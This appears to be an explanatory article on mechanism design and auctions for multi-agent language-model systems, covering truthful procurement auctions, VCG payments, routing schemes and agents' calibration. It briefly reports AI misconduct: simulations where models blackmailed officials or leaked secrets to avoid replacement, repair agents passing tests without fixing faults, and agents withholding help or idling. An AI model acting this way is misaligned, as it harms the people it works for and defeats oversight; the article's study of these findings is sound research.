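# Mechanism design and incentives in multi-agent systems built from language models

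## Why language-model agents need incentives

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through a prompt and a set of tools on behalf of an owner. A multi-agent system puts several such agents on one job. Typically, a supervising agent splits the job into parts, assigns them and combines the results. This arrangement needs rules, which matter more when the agents do not all serve the same interest. Most of the theory comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for participants with their own goals and knowledge. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the name to papers by the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1972 and 1973. Researchers began applying mechanism design to language models much more recently. SIGecom's *Workshops* (2026), from the programme of a July conference on economics and computation, lists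 one meeting on mechanism design with language models and another on incentive-based AI alignment.

These systems are already large. The Chinese company Moonshot reported up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.5 system, then 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6 (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*). Anthropic has described sixteen copies of its model Claude building a C compiler in parallel. In both cases one company supplies all the agents, but K2.6 also came with a research preview in which agents from different vendors work together.

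### A software repair with several providers

Suppose a small company wants a bug in its software fixed. Several providers, or owners who sell an agent's work, compete for the job. One agent searches the code and logs for the cause, another writes the fix, and a third checks the fix before the company accepts it. The company, or requester, is the principal, meaning the party that the system works for and that sets its rules.

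The most obvious source of conflict between agents is that they have different owners. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) makes this point about computers on the internet, which belong to different people and "will likely do what is most beneficial to their owners". For example, a provider that charges by the hour earns more when its agent takes longer to search, and a provider that owns both the repair agent and the agent checking the repair benefits from a lenient check.

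Training can also give agents conflicting goals. Zhang sorts the rewards developers use for teams into eight families, including rewards shared by the whole team, rewards for individual agents, and rewards for system properties such as the speed gained by working in parallel. A code-checking agent trained with a reward for every fault it flags will tend to flag harmless lines, while a repair agent trained with a reward for passing tests may pass them without fixing the fault. Prompts can also create conflict between identical models, for example if one is told to keep costs down and the other to miss nothing. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes such mixed motives with a number between 0 and 1, which is the weight an agent puts on its own payoff, with the remaining weight on the team's.

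These problems would matter little if the requester could see everything. But agents and their providers have what economists call private information. The provider of the repair agent knows how much computing time the job takes and roughly how often the agent succeeds, and the search agent has read files that nobody else has opened. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives several reasons why a supervisor cannot simply observe this information. Each agent works from its own limited context, the computation inside a model is hard to interpret, and its reasoning reaches the supervisor selectively or not at all. Full logs would help, but a requester who read all of them would gain little by delegating.

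Adverse selection arises when the requester cannot tell how good an agent is before assigning the job, so a provider can pass off a weak agent as a strong one. Once the job is assigned, there is also moral hazard, because an agent may be tempted to skip useful work that is demanding and hard to observe. For example, the checking agent might read the repair and never run the tests.

### A second-price auction for the repair

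A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into decisions and payments. The payments matter because, when a rule without them must choose among three or more possible outcomes and participants may rank those outcomes in any order, either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting a preference or one participant dictates the result. This is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* derives from Arrow's theorem on voting.

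Suppose the search agent has found the fault, and providers A, B and C can write equally good repairs at costs of 2, 3 and 5 dollars. Each provider knows only its own cost. The requester wants the cheapest provider to do the work and needs a rule for setting the price.

If the winner is paid its own bid, each agent has to guess what the others will bid. A earns nothing by bidding its true cost of 2 dollars, so it should ask for more, and how much more depends on the others. If A knows that B's cost is 3, it can bid 2.99. Bids of 2.99, 3 and 5 are then an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. If A wrongly expects its closest rival to bid 4 and bids 3.50, B can win the job by bidding 3.40, even though B costs more to run.

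Under William Vickrey's second-price rule, bidders don't need to guess what their rivals will bid. In a procurement auction, where sellers compete to be paid for a task, the lowest bidder gets the job and the requester pays it the second-lowest bid. Each row below changes one provider's bid while the other two bid their true costs.

| Provider and true cost | Its bid | Result | Its profit |
|---|---:|---|---:|
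| A, 2 dollars | 2.00 (honest) | A wins, receives 3 | 1 |
| A, 2 dollars | 2.90 | A wins, receives 3 | 1 |
| A, 2 dollars | 4.00 | B wins, receives 4 | 0 |
| A, 2 dollars | 1.00 | A wins, receives 3 | 1 |
| B, 3 dollars | 3.00 (honest) | A wins, receives 3 | 0 |
| B, 3 dollars | 1.00 | B wins, receives 2 | −1 |
| C, 5 dollars | 5.00 (honest) | A wins, receives 3 | 0 |
| C, 5 dollars | 1.00 | C wins, receives 2 | −3 |

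To prove this in general, let *c* be a provider's cost and *p* the lowest bid among its rivals. A provider that wins earns *p* − *c*, so its own bid affects only whether it wins. It wants to win when *p* is above *c* and lose when *p* is below *c*, and bidding exactly *c* achieves both. Overstating its cost risks losing a profitable job, and understating it risks winning an unprofitable one.

The argument holds for any *p*, so the provider doesn't need to know or guess what the others will do. The auction is therefore dominant-strategy truthful, meaning that honest reporting is best for each agent whatever the others report. It also satisfies voluntary participation (individual rationality). An honest agent is never worse off for entering, because it pays nothing if it loses and receives at least its cost if it wins.

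The requester pays 3 dollars for work that costs A 2 dollars, and it pays the extra dollar because it doesn't know A's cost. The proof also assumes that the repairs are equally good and that a provider's payoff is fixed before the bidding starts. These assumptions may not hold in a real repair job. The second may fail for a language model because changing its prompt may change its preferences.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

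The same idea extends to any decision that affects several agents at once. For each possible outcome $a$, let $v_j(a)$ be the value that agent $j$ reports for it, a negative number if the outcome puts the agent to expense. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule the principal picks the outcome $a^*$ with the highest total reported value and pays each agent $i$

$$t_i=\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a^*)\;-\;\max_{b\in A_{-i}}\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(b),$$

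where $A_{-i}$ is the set of outcomes still possible if agent $i$ stays away. The payment is the difference agent $i$'s presence makes to everybody else. In the auction above, the other providers bear no cost when A does the work; without A, provider B would have to do it at a cost of 3. A therefore receives 0 − (−3) = 3 dollars, as before.

Agent $i$'s payoff is its own true value for $a^*$ plus its payment. This sum equals the total value to all the agents, minus a term that agent $i$ cannot affect. Agent $i$ therefore does best by reporting honestly, which lets the principal find the outcome that maximizes the total.

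VCG selects the providers who can do the work at the lowest total cost, but this does not always give the requester the smallest bill. Suppose one provider can search for 1 dollar, another can write the repair for 2, and a third can do both for 5. VCG chooses the first two and pays the searcher 5 − 2 = 3 dollars and the repairer 5 − 1 = 4, so the requester spends 7 dollars on a job the third provider could have done for 5. Novikov notes that VCG payments do not in general balance, so an outside party may have to fund the difference. Better design cannot always fix this. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when one buyer and one seller each have a private valuation and the possible ranges overlap, no mechanism can guarantee every worthwhile trade while keeping honest reports in equilibrium, participation voluntary and the budget balanced.

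Computation is another limit on VCG. With hundreds of agents and many tasks, the exact optimum may be infeasible to compute, and Nisan and Ronen pointed out that honesty usually stops being the best policy if the principal uses an approximation instead. VCG also suits only goals that are sums of the agents' values. Nisan and Ronen studied a different goal, which is to finish the last of many tasks as early as possible. With *n* agents, their truthful rule could take up to *n* times as long as the best schedule, and they conjectured that no deterministic truthful rule has a better guarantee. Novikov reports that the conjecture was proved in 2023. A requester who cares more about the deadline than the price may therefore have to accept a much later finish to get honest reports.

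### Agents with a single owner

When the providers are separate companies, we can explain their conflict of interest without a theory of what goes on inside a model. Rauba and colleagues argue more broadly that delegation among language models is a principal-agent problem whenever there is private information and goals conflict, including between a supervising model and its sub-agents. Economists use this term when one party, the principal, delegates to another, the agent, who knows more and may have different goals. Rauba and colleagues call the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does "agency loss". They divide the remedies into rules that restrict what agents can do and payments that change which actions benefit them.

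The evidence cited for conflicting goals comes largely from safety tests. In simulations by Anthropic, models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. Those scenarios threatened the model or gave it a goal that conflicted with its employer's, so they are weak evidence of how often a sub-agent doing a routine repair has its own goals.

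Rauba and colleagues also answer the objection that language models are not the rational maximisers of economic theory. They reply that developers train models to optimise an objective, so the assumption of rationality fits models better than it fits people. This does not seem to follow, because training under a reward does not ensure that a deployed model will respond to a payment someone offers it later. Whether models respond to such offers has to be tested by experiment. The assumption is safer for the provider, a business that chooses which model to run, how much computing time to spend and what to bid.

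The natural alternative to incentives is to keep the agents under one owner and tell them to cooperate. An owner who controls the weights, prompts and logs doesn't need an auction to get honest cost reports. Hao and colleagues describe cooperative systems this way, with agents acting as a team and looking for the joint action that maximises a common measure of welfare.

Instructions alone do not reliably make language-model agents cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of the same model tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Agents could send information without penalty and keep their own copy, and all were instructed to "maximize the system's overall revenue". A scripted policy that requested information, sent it and submitted tasks immediately finished about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.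 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 161, OpenAI's o3-mini 103 and the more capable o3 only 34. When the environment answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95% of the scripted total, but it reached only 15% when the environment made the requests and o3 had to answer them.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that several models withheld help for no gain. The evidence is less clear for o3-mini. Without intervention, it answered about 95% of requests, but its output fell from 50% of the scripted total to 17% when the environment issued the requests, so the volume of requests may have mattered as well as willingness. Another limitation is that the models date from 2025. Still, the effective remedy depended on the problem. Spelling out the procedure roughly doubled the output of models that executed badly, while models that withheld information improved with a small bonus for each truthful message.

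Training can also lead an agent to contribute less. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, examined a system in which one agent plans and another reasons through the steps. The two agents use the same weights and share one reward for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or restated the plan, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. A prompt discouraging trivial answers raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still influenced the work less than it had before training.

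Zhang and colleagues trace the agents' idleness to the training formula, not to selfishness. The formula divides the learning signal from each run by the number of turns in it. The shorter of two equally successful runs therefore tends to be reinforced more strongly, and runs in which an agent contributes nothing tend to be short. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A single owner can therefore do without the auction but must still decide what to reward, and a small mistake in that decision can make agents idle in the way economists expect of a shirking employee.

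When agents have different owners, the requester can hardly rely on instructions, because it controls neither the prompts nor the training of a provider's agent. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, uses mechanisms that are meant to work even among agents that pursue only their own interests. That is a sensible standard for the repair job, where the requester may know nothing about a provider except its bid.

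### Five decisions for the requester

The requester first allocates the work, deciding which agent searches, which repairs, which checks, and at what price. It then decides how much the agents should communicate. The search agent could send the repair agent everything it read or one line, and every message takes time and money to process. The requester must also score reports and evidence, such as the checking agent's statement that the repair works, often before anyone knows whether it does. If the repair succeeds, the requester must divide credit among agents whose contributions depended on one another.

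The remaining decision is how to defend all of these rules against manipulation. Even the small auction above needs a defence. No provider can gain by misreporting alone, but if B agrees to bid 5 dollars instead of 3, the requester pays A 5 dollars instead of 3, and the two providers can split the extra 2 dollars.

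## Assigning tasks by auction

The software repair auction assumed that all three providers could do the job equally well. Real agents often fail, and an agent that fails on one task may succeed on another. A requester could follow a fixed rule, such as always hiring the model with the best average record. An auction can do better if providers know something the requester doesn't about their own costs and chances of success on a particular task.

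*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) makes this argument with two agents, one cheap and the other more expensive but better on average. Suppose a working repair is worth 5 dollars. The cheap agent costs 1 dollar per attempt and succeeds on 50% of tasks, the better agent costs 3 dollars and succeeds on 80%, and their successes are independent. Always hiring the better agent yields a net value of 0.8 × 5 − 3 = 1 dollar per task, always hiring the cheap one yields 1.50 dollars, and always running both yields 0.50 dollars. Now suppose that each agent knows in advance whether it can solve the task, and that the requester pays only for success. Agents that would fail stay out and the cheapest capable agent wins, so the net value rises to 0.5 × (5 − 1) + 0.5 × 0.8 × (5 − 3) = 2.80 dollars per task.

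Fradkin and Krishnan prove that, with this perfect self-knowledge, the market does at least as well as each of the three fixed rules. Their comparison omits another simple rule, trying the cheap agent first and hiring the better one only if the repair fails its tests. In this example that rule yields 2 dollars and requires no self-knowledge, so the case for an auction is weaker when checking is cheap.

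Fradkin and Krishnan argue that a model's success on a particular task is hard to predict even when its design is public. They add that an agent also includes its owner's tools, computing environment and stored data, which an outside requester cannot see. They make both points in response to the objection that there are only a few leading models and a requester can test them itself.

### The breakeven bid

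Suppose the contract pays a provider *b* dollars if the repair works and nothing if it fails. The provider spends *c* on computing either way and owes a penalty *L* for a failure. If its chance of success is *p*, its expected profit is *pb* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The bid at which this profit is zero is

$$b^*=\frac{c+L(1-p)}{p}.$$

In MarketBench's auction, a single model bids against a secret reserve price drawn at random between $0 and $1. If the bid is at or below the reserve, the model gets the job and is paid the reserve price if it succeeds. As in the second-price auction, the bid decides only whether the model wins, so the model does best to bid its breakeven price. But it has to calculate that price from its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong.

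The table below shows this calculation for an agent with a cost of $0.10, a penalty of $2 and a true success rate of 0.8.

| Agent's estimate of *p* | Breakeven bid | Share of auctions won | Average profit per auction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.80 (correct) | 0.625 | 37.5% | 0.056 |
| 0.93 | 0.26 | 74% | 0.002 |

The underconfident agent loses every auction, including those it should win. The overconfident agent wins twice as often as it should, and many of the extra jobs lose money. At a price of 0.40 dollars, for example, it can expect to lose 0.18 dollars. These losses cancel almost all the profit from its good jobs, even though its estimate is only 13 percentage points too high.

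### How well models price their own work

Fradkin and Krishnan tested six models on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, each with tests that show whether a fix works. Each model read the problem and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) it would use. They compared these forecasts with actual runs and calculated each model's bids with the formula above. The last column below gives the profit of a bidder that always predicts correctly whether it can solve a task.

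| Model | Stated chance | Actual success | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
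| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The models were about equally good at the work, but their stated chances of success ranged from 61% to 93%, so the auction mostly rewarded confidence. GPT-5.2 solved as many tasks as Gemini but won about one-sixteenth as many auctions. Only the two Claude models made better forecasts than they would have by stating their average success rate for every task.

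Gemini's profit looks too high for the stated rules. A model that fails on 19% of tasks and wins 85% of auctions would owe about $0.33 per task in penalties if it won the tasks it would fail as often as the ones it would solve. Its revenue could hardly exceed $0.40. Gemini's forecasts were too poor to suggest that it avoided tasks it would fail, so the profit figure may not count the penalty in full.

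Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a short summary of its record on the other tasks, including its success rate, its past over- or underconfidence and how far it had underestimated its token use. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%, but average profit barely changed, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. Such a summary corrects a model's general level of confidence, but to bid profitably, a model also has to predict which tasks it will fail.

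A live test gave a similar result. The six models bid for 50 of the tasks, and a failed task went to a different model for a second try. This market solved 29 tasks, against 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone with two tries. When the researchers ran the market again, it solved only 23, while a single model that assigned the same workers without bids solved 27. Adding track records to the bidding raised the market's total to 28. Two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. The benefit of the first market probably came from having several different models to try.

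Newer models have since replaced all six, but more recent tests also show overconfidence. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, gave itself an 88% chance on a task that it failed in all 32 attempts. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time.

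Overconfidence would matter less if agents could still rank tasks by difficulty. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured this for small, older Qwen2.5 agents doing household tasks in a text simulation. Over the first few steps, the agents' confidence distinguished easy tasks from hard ones fairly well, scoring about 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the first step, it barely predicted which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Ranking tasks by difficulty is useful to a bidder, but a requester may be able to see for itself which tasks are hard, and an auction depends on agents knowing where they differ from their rivals.

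### Correcting the bids

If agents misjudge themselves in a consistent way, the requester can correct their estimates before comparing bids. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) does this for the separate steps of a reasoning problem. It adjusts each model's stated confidence using that model's record on similar tasks, subtracts a penalty based on price and speed, and gives the step to the model with the highest result. Agora scored 71.9% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 68.1% for the stronger of its two models alone and 69.3% for the best competing router. On scientific programming it scored 44.4%, below a rival method's 45.4%. Agora has no payment rule to give separate owners a reason to be honest, so it suits a single owner who wants better routing.

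A router can also assign tasks without bids. In a test of 60 short assistant tasks, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) compared motivational prompts with a rule that sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowed one retry after a failed check. The rule raised success on calendar scheduling, where the smaller model had room to improve. The motivational prompts did not raise it, as the smaller model solved 60% of the scheduling tasks with a neutral prompt and 53% with a persuasive one. The models did not overclaim on these tasks, which were short and externally checked.

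*COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that chooses between doing a subtask itself and hiring a contractor. The agent matches the subtask to contractors' advertised skills, then adds the costs of delay, data transfer, integration and risk to each contractor's price. On 240 real tasks, the agent saved 20.3% when it sometimes chose at random instead of following its calculation, compared with 1.9% when it made no random choices. An agent relying only on the cost formula therefore missed most of the worthwhile contracts, perhaps because it never learned how good untried contractors were.

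COALESCE takes prices and advertised skills largely as given, though a contractor could exaggerate both. A 2026 workshop poster by M. von Allmen, cited in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), addresses truthful allocation among agents that describe their own skills in text. Three other recent designs set payments so that it is in bidders' interest to report numbers honestly.

### STAR: an auction for a whole workflow

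Auctioning each task separately can waste money when the tasks share context. Suppose a strong model plans a repair, a cheap model makes a routine edit and the strong model checks the result. The cheap model must read everything the strong model has produced, and the strong model must then read the revised version. A provider that keeps consecutive tasks can reuse text it has already processed, which costs much less than processing it from scratch. The two handovers can therefore cost more than the cheap edit saves.

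*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an auction called STAR for this problem. The requester first lists the tasks, the text that passes between them and the providers able to do each one. It can then calculate each provider's workload, $q_i$, under any assignment of tasks. The workload is the amount of text the provider must read and write, with a discount for text it can reuse. All of this is public, and the provider's only private information is its cost per unit of workload, which it reports to the auction as $b_i$.

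STAR replaces each reported cost $c$ with a "virtual cost", $\phi_i(c)=c+F_i(c)/f_i(c)$, because choosing the assignment with the lowest reported cost can leave the requester with a large bill. Here $F_i(c)$ is the probability that provider $i$'s cost is at most $c$, and $f_i$ is the corresponding density. If the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $a$ and $d$, the virtual cost is $2c-a$.

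For example, a provider whose cost could be anywhere from 0 to 10 and is actually 5 has a virtual cost of 10. A rival with a range of 4 to 10 and a cost of 6 has a virtual cost of 8, so it gets the work despite being more expensive. STAR sometimes turns away the cheaper provider to limit what it must pay that provider on other occasions, because a provider that wins even when it reports a high cost can demand a high payment when its cost is low.

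STAR assigns the tasks so that the total of virtual cost times workload is as small as possible. It then pays each provider

$$\text{payment}_i=W_i(b_i)\,b_i+\int_{b_i}^{\bar c_i}W_i(x)\,dx,$$

where $W_i(x)$ is the workload the provider would have received if it had reported $x$, and $\bar c_i$ is its highest possible cost. Suppose a provider with a cost of 2 dollars per unit would receive three units of work for any report below 3 dollars, one unit for reports between 3 and 4, and none above 4. An honest report earns it 2 × 3 = 6 dollars plus an integral of 3 + 1 = 4 dollars, for a total of 10. In effect, the requester pays for each unit at the highest report that would still have won it: one unit at 4 dollars and two at 3 dollars. If the provider reports 3.50 instead, it gets one unit and 4 dollars, and its profit falls from 4 dollars to 2.

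This works because a higher report never brings a provider more work. Suppose assignment $A$ is best when the provider's virtual cost is $s$, and $A'$ is best when it rises to $s'$. Then $A$ costs no more than $A'$ at $s$, and $A'$ costs no more than $A$ at $s'$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(s'-s)(q_i(A')-q_i(A))\le 0$, so the provider's workload cannot rise. The argument holds even if changing one report reassigns several neighbouring tasks, but it requires the requester to find the exact best assignment.

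Under STAR, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for providers, and an honest provider always recovers its cost. STAR also has the lowest expected payment of any deterministic rule with these two properties, provided that costs are independent, their distributions are known and virtual costs never fall as costs rise. If the requester has the distributions wrong, truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy, but the expected payment may not be the lowest possible.

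Liu and colleagues tested STAR on simulated workflows with simulated providers, comparing it with a truthful auction that also accounted for reused text but ranked providers by their plain costs. STAR cut the requester's bill by 22% to 31% when providers' cost distributions differed strongly in shape. When the distributions were all uniform, the saving was only 1.5% to 3.3%, and it was statistically clear in just 2 of 24 test settings. Modest errors in the assumed shapes made little difference. In one of the strongly differing cases, STAR lowered the requester's bill from 2.53 to 1.84 units but made the work less efficient, raising the providers' actual costs from 1.26 to 1.45.

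Reusing text saves more when there is more of it to reuse. In workflows where one task fed 100 others, planning around reuse cut computing costs by 67% when each transfer was 16 times as long as the receiving task's output, and by 2% when the two were equally long. STAR also assumes that every listed provider will do its task well enough, so it handles unknown costs but not the unknown chances of success that caused trouble in MarketBench.

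### EA-RAM: payment after an imperfect check

In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) propose EA-RAM, an auction that accounts for errors in both the provider's estimate of its chance of success and the requester's assessment of the finished work.

Each provider reports its cost and the probability that the requester will accept its answer. If a correct answer is worth *V*, the provider's score is *V* times the reported probability, minus the reported cost. The provider with the highest positive score wins. The requester then checks the winner's answer by a method it committed to in advance. If it accepts the answer, it pays the winner *V* − *H*, where *H* is the second-highest score (or zero if that is negative). If it rejects the answer, the winner owes *H*.

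Suppose *V* is 20 dollars, and the winning provider has a cost of 12.80 dollars and expects its answer to be accepted with probability 0.9. Its honest score is 0.9 × 20 − 12.80 = 5.20. If the runner-up's score is 4, the winner receives 16 dollars for an accepted answer and pays 4 dollars for a rejected one, so its expected profit is 1.20 dollars, the gap between the two scores. Exaggerating its chance of acceptance would not change either payment. It could only make the provider win when the runner-up's score exceeds its own honest score, and it would then expect to lose money.

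Honest scoring is therefore a dominant strategy, but the rule uses only the combination of a provider's reported cost and chance of acceptance, so neither can be verified separately. The proof assumes that a provider would learn nothing from rivals' scores about whether the requester will accept its work. If those scores would change its estimate of the chance of acceptance by at most *δ*, the provider can gain at most *Vδ* by misreporting.

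But an honest provider can still lose money on average if it overestimates its chance of acceptance. If the winner's real chance is 0.8, it loses $0.80 on average instead of earning $1.20. Charging for failed work also requires providers to keep money on deposit, and Chen and colleagues suggest a reserve fund for this.

The requester bears the cost of its own mistakes. When its check is right, it gains *H*, or 4 dollars, whether or not the answer is correct. When it accepts a wrong answer, it pays 16 dollars for nothing. Chen and colleagues show that the requester breaks even on average if it is strict enough, or if competition keeps *H* high enough to cover the losses from its errors.

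They also show that when the two errors lead the auction to choose the wrong provider, the value lost is at most $2VL(M_1+M_2)$, where $M_1$ and $M_2$ measure the typical sizes of the checking and forecasting errors and $L$ is the steepest rate at which success rises with ability. This bound is loose. For the standard logistic curve $L$ is 1/4, so with $V = 20$ and errors of 0.5 each, the bound allows a loss of 10, although the best provider in their simulation would create a net value of only 5.25.

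Chen and colleagues tested EA-RAM on RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers and costs for 11 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 70B, all now several generations old. EA-RAM had the best trade-off between cost and quality on all six sets of questions. Its lead over the best centralised router was clear for programming (0.805 against 0.775 on their quality measure) and mathematics (0.673 against 0.656), but was 0.005 or less on the other four. The bids came from small prediction programs trained on each model's past answers. The models did not estimate their own chances of success, and no provider tried to cheat. The test therefore shows that separate predictors can route questions well, but the claims about incentives still rest on the theorem.

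### IEMAS: matching many clients to many agents

STAR and EA-RAM each have one requester. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) considers a market where many clients need agents at the same time and each agent can take only a few jobs. It has the form of a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers submit prices. An intermediary predicts the quality, delay and cost of every pairing of client and agent, using the length of the request, how busy the agent is and how much earlier conversation the agent can reuse. The intermediary updates its predictions after each job.

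The intermediary subtracts each pair's predicted cost from its value to the client and discards pairs with a negative result. It then computes exactly which set of matches has the highest total. This would take too long with thousands of agents, so IEMAS first groups agents by size and speciality and runs a separate market in each group. Clients pay according to the VCG rule. For example, suppose one agent has a single free slot. The first client values it at 10 dollars and would cost 2 to serve, and the second values it at 7 and would cost 3. The first client gets the slot and pays 6 dollars, which is the 2-dollar cost of the work plus the 4 dollars of net value that the second client would have received.

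IEMAS makes honesty a dominant strategy for clients only. The proof assumes that agents report their costs honestly, because the intermediary can measure how much text each agent processes. But measuring the text doesn't reveal what it costs the provider to process. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a provider that posts a price above its cost, which is the behaviour procurement auctions are meant to prevent. The assumption does ensure that clients' payments cover the agents' stated costs, which VCG rules don't generally guarantee when both sides can misreport.

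In experiments with small Llama and Qwen models, IEMAS reused 80% of the text in multi-turn conversations, compared with 53% for the next-best router. The published cost saving is about 35%, but the saving was 27% against the cheapest competing router in the same results. On a second set of conversations, another router was slightly cheaper, and on a set of complex questions, IEMAS saved 16%. These results support planning around reused text, as STAR does. They provide little evidence about incentives, because none of the competing routers had to deal with dishonest bidders.

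### Agents whose preferences depend on their prompt

All these guarantees assume that a bidder has definite costs or values when it bids. A language model may rank the same two outcomes differently under different prompts. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims to prove that VCG therefore fails for language-model agents, because under any payment scheme some choice of prompts gives an agent a reason to lie.

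Guo's proof concerns an agent that prefers outcome *a* under its actual prompt and outcome *a′* under another. Guo argues that the agent can gain by bidding as if it had the other prompt. However, the proof reverses the sign of the VCG payment. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) gives the standard rule, under which each agent pays the value that others lose because it participates. Under Guo's formula, an agent instead receives a payment for causing such a loss.

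Suppose the agent values *a* at 10 and *a′* at 8 under its actual prompt, while the others together value them at 5 and 1. VCG chooses *a*. If the agent lies to obtain *a′*, it loses 2 in value and must pay 4 for the harm to the others, leaving it worse off by 6. If the payment's sign were reversed, the agent would receive 4 and be better off by 2, which is the gain that Guo's proof relies on.

The same holds for any numbers. Fixing the prompt fixes the agent's values, so the usual argument for honesty under VCG applies. The agent's hypothetical preferences under another prompt do not matter, and the theorem is therefore wrong as stated.

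If an agent's prompt changes during the auction or between the bid and the work, an honest bid may reflect preferences that the agent no longer has. The auction's own messages could also change those preferences.

When agents have separate owners, the natural reply is that the bidder is the owner, not the model. The owner receives the payment, pays for the computing, and wants a profit whatever the prompt says. It chooses the prompt as it would any other equipment, to make the agent cheaper or more reliable. Fradkin and Krishnan similarly envisage markets in which owners pay for their agents' tokens. The reply is less helpful inside a single company, where a sub-agent may have no financial interest and no preferences beyond its prompt and training.

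Even a profit-seeking owner can do badly if it lets a model choose the bids. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), models received their valuations in the prompt and bid in a sealed VCG auction, but only some of them bid truthfully. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, report that models make mistakes in second-price auctions but play better in "obviously strategy-proof" ones, where, whenever a bidder has to choose, the worst result of acting honestly is at least as good as the best result of deviating.

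Guo recommends the same kind of auction, and this advice doesn't depend on the faulty proof. For the software repair, the requester could start at 6 dollars and gradually lower the price. Each provider would only need to compare the current price with its own cost, and would stay in while the price covered it. The auction would end when only one provider remained. C would leave at 5 dollars and B at 3, so A would win and receive 3 dollars, as in the sealed auction. An owner could also use ordinary code instead of the model to calculate the breakeven bid from records of what similar jobs cost and how often they succeeded.

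## Auctions over a jointly written text

The auctions described so far assign each task to one agent. When models with different owners write a single text, the owners compete for influence over its wording. Most research on this problem concerns advertising. For example, an airline and a resort may both want the same space on a web page, and each has a language model that writes its advertisements. The page's publisher could sell the space to the higher bidder, but one advertisement for both the flight and the resort may be worth more.

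A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, which are called the next-token distribution. After the words "Visit Hawaii with", the airline's model would give a high probability to the airline's name, and the resort's model would do the same for the resort's name.

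### The token auction

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposed selling influence over each token. Each agent gives the auctioneer access to its model and bids a single number. At every step, an aggregation function combines the agents' distributions, the auctioneer draws the next token from the result, and a payment function sets what each agent owes.

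The simplest aggregation function is an average weighted by the bids. If agent $i$ bids $b_i$ and gives token $t$ the probability $p_i(t)$, the combined probability is

$$q(t)=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,p_i(t)}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

Suppose the only two possible tokens are the airline's name and the resort's name. The airline's distribution is (0.8, 0.2) and the resort's is (0.1, 0.9). If the airline bids 2 and the resort bids 1, the airline's name has probability (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1)/3, so the combined distribution is about (0.57, 0.43). If the airline raises its bid to 3, the result is (0.625, 0.375), which is closer to the airline's own distribution.

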